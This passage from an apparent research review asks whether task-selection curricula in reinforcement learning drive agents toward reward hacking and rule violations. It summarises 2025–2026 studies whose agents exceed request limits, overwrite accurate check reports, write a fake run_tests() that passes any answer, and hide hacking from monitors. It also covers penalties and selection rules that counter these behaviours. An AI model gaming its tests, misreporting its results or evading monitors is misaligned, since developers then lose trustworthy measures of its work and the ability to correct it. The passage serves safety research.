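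There is little evidence that the difference comes from the penalty for moving away from the original model, though that is a natural explanation. Only Plaut compared two strengths of penalty, and average persistence was 84 per cent with both. He also points out that the safety training used the same penalty as the later helpfulness training and still changed the models much more.

The kind of task probably matters too, though no study isolated its effect. A model practising mathematics has no opportunity to delete files or click on a phishing link, whereas SEAgent practised in real programs and became much less careful in them. An agent that chose its own tasks from real computer work would resemble SEAgent more than a model practising mathematics.

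The measured loss of safety depends on the test. The smaller coding model gave safe answers to 70.5 per cent of HarmBench's requests before Absolute Zero's training and 63.5 per cent after. A developer who looked only at that score might have accepted the loss in exchange for a better model, without noticing that the model would now write malicious software almost every time it was asked.

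## Experiments that change the mix or order of tasks

Two 2026 studies of language models come close to the missing comparison, which would keep the model and training method the same and change only the tasks or their order. In both, a model can earn reward by breaking a rule or cheating a test, and both found that the mix or order of tasks strongly affects how soon it learns to do so. But researchers set the tasks in both studies, so any conclusion about learning-progress curiosity is an inference.

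### Tasks on which violations pay

For *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built more than 800 tasks in the style of office and software work. In one family, the API tasks, the agent has a list of computing jobs that it can run on its own machine or send to an outside service. The instructions allow it a fixed number of requests to the service, but nothing stops it from sending more. The reward measures finished work, and each extra request can help the agent finish more.

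In every such task, the agent can reach the basic goal without breaking any requirement, but the highest reward for a compliant course of action, V_c, is lower than the highest reward for a violating one, V_s. Shen verified this by running example solutions through the same tools the agent uses and by calculating V_c or an upper limit on it. In one task about releasing billing software, V_c is 0.87 and a violating course earns 0.91. A violation counts as profitable only if it earns more than any compliant course could, so careless violations that gain nothing don't count. The theorem on safety drift predicts a loss of safety on these tasks, because the more successful paths are less safe.

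Shen trained the agent, Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion parameters), with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the work. The instructions stated the requirements throughout training and testing, so the agent did not have to guess them.

### A quarter of the mix

Each task also had a twin with the same jobs, tools and reward but wider permissions that allowed the extra requests. Shen could therefore change the share of conflict tasks without changing the work. The table shows how often the agent committed a profitable violation in 48 attempts at new tasks with tight limits. In the allocation tasks, the agent divides a budget over several periods and can overspend it.

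| Share of conflict tasks in training | Stage | API tasks | Allocation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| 25% | Early | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| 100% | Early | 81.3% | 37.5% |
| 25% | End of run | 97.9% | 83.3% |
| About 50% | End of run | 95.8% | 50.0% |
| 100% | End of run | 95.8% | 68.8% |

The two early rows compare equal amounts of training on the same 64 underlying tasks. At this stage, the mix made a large difference on the API tasks. The agent trained on 25 per cent conflict tasks had hardly changed, while the agent trained only on conflict tasks already broke the limit for profit four times out of five. This difference had disappeared by the end of the longer runs. After 128 updates to the model's weights, the agent in the 25 per cent run broke the limit 97.9 per cent of the time. That run used 256 tasks with eight attempts at each, so about 64 conflict tasks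 were enough to produce this behaviour.

The final rows show that diluting the conflict tasks did little more than delay the problem. They don't show that a lower share of conflict tasks is worse, because the runs had different lengths. During the delay, a developer who watched only useful work would have seen nothing wrong, because the same agent scored a perfect 1.000 on API tasks with wide permissions.

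Real training material may not be much cleaner than a set in which a quarter of the tasks are faulty. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions from a set that developers had used to train a coding agent. In 19.4 per cent of them, the program passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct repair in a case that the task described. Many of these may be honest mistakes, but the tests would reward a deliberate shortcut in the same way.

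### Spread to other tasks

Violations also appeared on tasks where Shen had seen none before. The untrained model had broken no rule in four attempts at each of nine API test tasks, but after training it committed profitable violations in 32 of 36 attempts at them. More attempts would probably have revealed violations by the untrained model on some of the nine, since a model that breaks the rule a fifth of the time has a 41 per cent chance of four attempts without a violation. But chance of this kind can't account for 32 violations in 36 attempts. In a fresh set of API tasks, 12 had shown no violations before training, and the trained agent committed profitable ones in 19 of 24 attempts at them.

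Cheating spread less strongly to different kinds of task. Shen trained another agent on three kinds of software maintenance and tested it on a fourth, which had a rule that automatic checks must produce the reports. The agent broke this rule in two of 24 attempts, compared with none before training, and gained nothing from either violation. In one saved case, it repaired everything, ran the checks, and then replaced their accurate reports with its own. An agent trained only on allocation and API tasks also cheated in a machine-learning exercise by leaving the answers in the data its program used to make predictions. Shen documents two such submissions but doesn't estimate how common they were.

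Higher reward didn't always mean more work on the task. In a software repair task, the agent could publish an old passing report instead of testing the current version. Training raised the number of attempts with violations that earned reward from one in 48 to all 48. Even when wider permissions allowed the shortcut, the agent's repair work fell from 0.93 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 means complete. A rule based on reward would count this as rapid improvement.

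### The same problems in a different order

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tested the effect of task order alone. Their main experiments used 992 programming problems with a loophole. They told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its answer, but didn't show it the function. The model could earn full reward by writing its own run_tests() that passed any answer. This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task the reward is supposed to measure. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which the model hacks in at least half of its answers.

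They built a simulator to predict the onset before training starts. For each problem it stores three probabilities: that the model solves it, that it hacks, and that it does something else. The simulation then works as follows:

1. Estimate the starting probabilities from the untrained model's answers.
2. Take the next problems in the planned order and draw simulated answers at random from their probabilities.
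3. Update the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the current batch.
4. Repeat to the end of the planned training, then run the whole simulation again, 100 times in all, to see how much the onset varies.

In simplified form, the update in step 3 is

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α strengthens or weakens tendencies that the model already has on a problem, and β adds new ones that it has picked up from other problems. Both depend on the latest batch of answers, and the simulator learns how from a few real training runs.

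Ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters were enough to predict the onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion. Across eight training set-ups, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average. The error was exactly zero for one set-up, presumably because hacking never reached half of the answers and the last step was counted as the onset. Excluding that set-up, the average error is 12.9 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5 per cent, so the onset varies a good deal by chance alone.

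Deng and colleagues then compared eight orderings in real training. Four were ordinary: random, easiest problems first, most hackable first, and most hackable last. They designed the other four by hand and chose them because the simulator predicted that hacking would start late under them. With these four, hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average than with the ordinary ones, and the model gave slightly more answers that were both honest and correct before that point.

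This is the clearest evidence that order matters by itself. But it compares ordinary orders with ones picked because hacking started late, so the gap shows how far a developer can shift the onset on purpose. An order chosen for another reason could have a different effect. The loophole also stayed open throughout. A better order delayed hacking and gave the developer more useful training before it began, but it didn't teach the model to leave run_tests() alone.

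The easiest-first order led to hacking sooner than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because it leaves the hard problems for the end, when few correct answers compete with hacking. Progress-driven learners also tend to move from easy tasks to hard ones, as the Minecraft agent did, so they may start hacking early too. The comparison is loose, though, because the easiest-first order was fixed, while a learning-progress rule would change its choice of tasks in response to hacking.

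The amount of early hacking was a poor predictor of when hacking would become widespread. In a second set of problems, which the model could pass by memorising the examples in the instructions, blatant memorised answers were rare at first but later became dominant. According to the simulator, hacking spread most strongly from a few problems. For one of these, a grid-colouring problem, the model had written a program that returned 580986 for a five-by-five grid and zero for most other sizes. A developer who removed only the most frequently hacked problems could easily leave that one in.

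### How a learning-progress rule would treat a loophole

Nobody has tested a learning-progress rule on tasks like these, but learning a loophole would count as progress under such a rule, because it raises the success rate just as learning a skill does.

Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.35 on a task with no loophole, and from 0.05 to 0.60 on a second task because the agent has found a loophole there. Its absolute learning progress is 0.05 on the first task and 0.55 on the second. If the agent divides its practice in proportion to progress, the task with the loophole gets 0.55/0.60, or about 92 per cent, of the practice.

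With three honest tasks and one loophole, all improving at these rates, the loophole would still get 79 per cent of the training, although it makes up only 25 per cent of the pool. Choosing a fifth of the tasks at random would lower its share only to 68 per cent. In Shen's early comparison, raising the share of faulty tasks from 25 to 100 per cent raised profitable violations on the API tasks from 18.8 to 81.3 per cent, so a rise from 25 to 79 per cent could plausibly make an agent learn the violation much sooner. It might not change the agent's final behaviour, since training on Shen's 25 per cent mix eventually led to the same result.

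A learnability score would react far less to the same event. Self-Evolving Curriculum's formula uses only the current success rates of 0.35 and 0.60, scores the two tasks almost equally, and would split practice between them about evenly. In this respect a learnability score is safer than a measure of actual learning progress, because it ignores how suddenly success has risen. A loophole is likely to produce sudden rises, since one false run_tests() works for every problem, while honest solutions have to be learned more or less one at a time.

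The effect would fade once the agent had mastered the loophole, because the rule's usual protection against getting stuck applies to loopholes too. If success on the loophole rose from 0.95 to 0.96 while success on the honest task was still rising by 0.05, the loophole's share of practice would drop to 17 per cent.

The habit of using the shortcut may well remain after the practice stops. Tasks without a loophole don't penalise it, and the agent now gets tasks with one too rarely to learn to behave differently on them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned shortcuts can also survive later safety training. And if the rule counts losses as well as gains, it would respond to a decline in cheating as if the agent were losing a skill. Suppose the developer adds some safety training, and success on the task with the loophole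 falls from 0.95 to 0.60 because the agent has partly stopped cheating. The rule would record a change of 0.35 and give that task most of the practice again. Unless the reward had changed too, the agent would probably relearn the shortcut.

All this assumes that the agent finds the loophole. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that most of the ordinary models it tested had little tendency to hack, and concluded that they can still benefit from reinforcement learning even when the reward is imperfect. But the researchers then took models that had not learned to hack and fine-tuned them on 2,000 worked examples. Including hacks in just 5 per cent of the examples was enough to make most of these models start hacking during later reinforcement learning. If an agent had picked up a little cheating anywhere in its training, a learning-progress rule could amplify it.

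### Violations measured under a learning-progress rule

*Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) counted violations while a learner followed a learning-progress rule, though in simulated navigation and not with a language model. The study compared ways of choosing practice goals for agents that had to avoid hazards. One of them, ALP-GMM, picks goals by absolute learning progress. In the simplest environment, a maze, each goal is a place to reach, and the agent incurs a cost when it enters a hazardous area. The researchers set the permitted cost at zero and added up the cost above that limit over all of training.

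In the maze, this total rose very rapidly under ALP-GMM, while it levelled off under most of the other methods. The agent also failed to reach the goals it was ultimately supposed to master. In another task, where a robot pushes a box, ALP-GMM performed about as well as a rival curriculum but less safely, even though every curriculum used the same learning method, which penalised hazards. So a penalty in the agent's training doesn't necessarily make up for a selection rule that takes no account of safety.

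Koprulu and colleagues explain that a curriculum that looks only at reward will propose goals inside the hazardous area but close to the start, because they are easy to reach and yield high reward. That explanation would also apply to ALP-GMM, but the study doesn't isolate learning progress as the cause. Two other curricula that ignored costs also accumulated violations quickly in the maze. The comparison without a curriculum used only the final goals, on the far side of the hazards, whereas ALP-GMM could place goals anywhere on the map. The study didn't include a learner that picked goals at random from the whole map, which would have shown how much of the harm came from following learning progress. Training without a curriculum wasn't reliably safer either, since it led to the fewest violations in the maze but some of the most elsewhere.

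The researchers' method starts with goals the agent can reach safely, then adds goals where it also performs well, and only then moves toward the final goals. It had the fewest safety violations in every environment among the methods that learned the task reliably. The agent gave up little to achieve this, which suggests that a selection rule can account for safety and keep the benefits of a curriculum, at least if someone has defined how to measure safety violations.

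Some rules for choosing training tasks can make an agent safer without measuring harm. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that learned to run to the corner would do well in training but fail when the cheese was somewhere else. With randomly chosen mazes, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless about 10 per cent of them had the cheese elsewhere. The researchers then selected mazes by regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the mouse got. This rule kept finding the rare mazes that exposed the mistake and gave the mouse more practice on them, so one per cent was enough for it to learn the right goal.

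Selecting tasks by learning progress wouldn't necessarily do the same. A mouse that always runs to the corner keeps failing in the unusual mazes, so its regret there is high but its progress is zero. Better selection can also correct a wrong goal only if the reward favours the right one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in those rare cases, but it isn't on Shen's tasks. An agent that obeys the limit there always earns less than it could, so its regret stays above zero, and a regret rule would keep returning to those tasks until the agent learned to break the limit.

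### Penalties for violations

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Shen subtracted a fixed penalty, λ, from the reward for any attempt in which the agent had broken a requirement at any point. In theory, compliance becomes the best policy as soon as

λ > V_s − V_c

In the billing task, with rewards of 0.91 and 0.87, anything above 0.04 might do. Shen used a penalty of 1.

When the penalty applied from the start of training, the agent became safer and more useful than the original model. On API tasks with tight limits, it completed 91.7 per cent of attempts without breaking a rule, compared with 72.9 per cent for the original model and 25.0 per cent for the agent trained only on work. Profitable violations fell to zero. The agent still used extra requests when it had permission, so it had not simply learned to avoid the outside service.

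Some of this carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Shen tested the agents on 32 release tasks in which the rules changed partway through, so that earlier test reports and approvals no longer counted. In a harder set, permission to use an outside company could also lapse and return. The agents had not trained on either kind of task. The table shows the share of attempts the agents completed without a violation.

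| Test tasks | Untrained model | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing rules | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Changing rules and permissions | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

The rise from 53.1 to 89.1 per cent is the difference between two ways of training. The gain over the untrained model is 22 points. On the harder tasks, the agent with the penalty still broke a rule in nearly half of its attempts, so safe behaviour transferred only partly when several requirements interacted.

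The penalty was also much better at preventing the habit than at removing it. Shen continued training an agent that had already learned to break rules, both with and without the penalty. The agent broke a rule in 34 of 48 attempts at the API tasks with the penalty, and in 44 of 48 without it. The penalty was large enough that breaking a rule was never worthwhile, but a heavily practised habit doesn't disappear as soon as the incentive for it is gone. This is another reason to have harm checks ready before a new kind of task enters the pool, because by the time the practice log shows a sudden burst of progress, the agent may already have learned the violation.

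A penalty also requires a check that detects the violation. Shen could write one for each task because the environments recorded every relevant action. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used six toy environments in which a monitor missed some of the cheating, and penalties failed to suppress what it missed. The researchers had tuned the environments to produce this failure, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it does. Deng and colleagues warn that a penalty based on a monitor can also teach a model to hide its hacking, and the hidden hacking would then count as learning progress.
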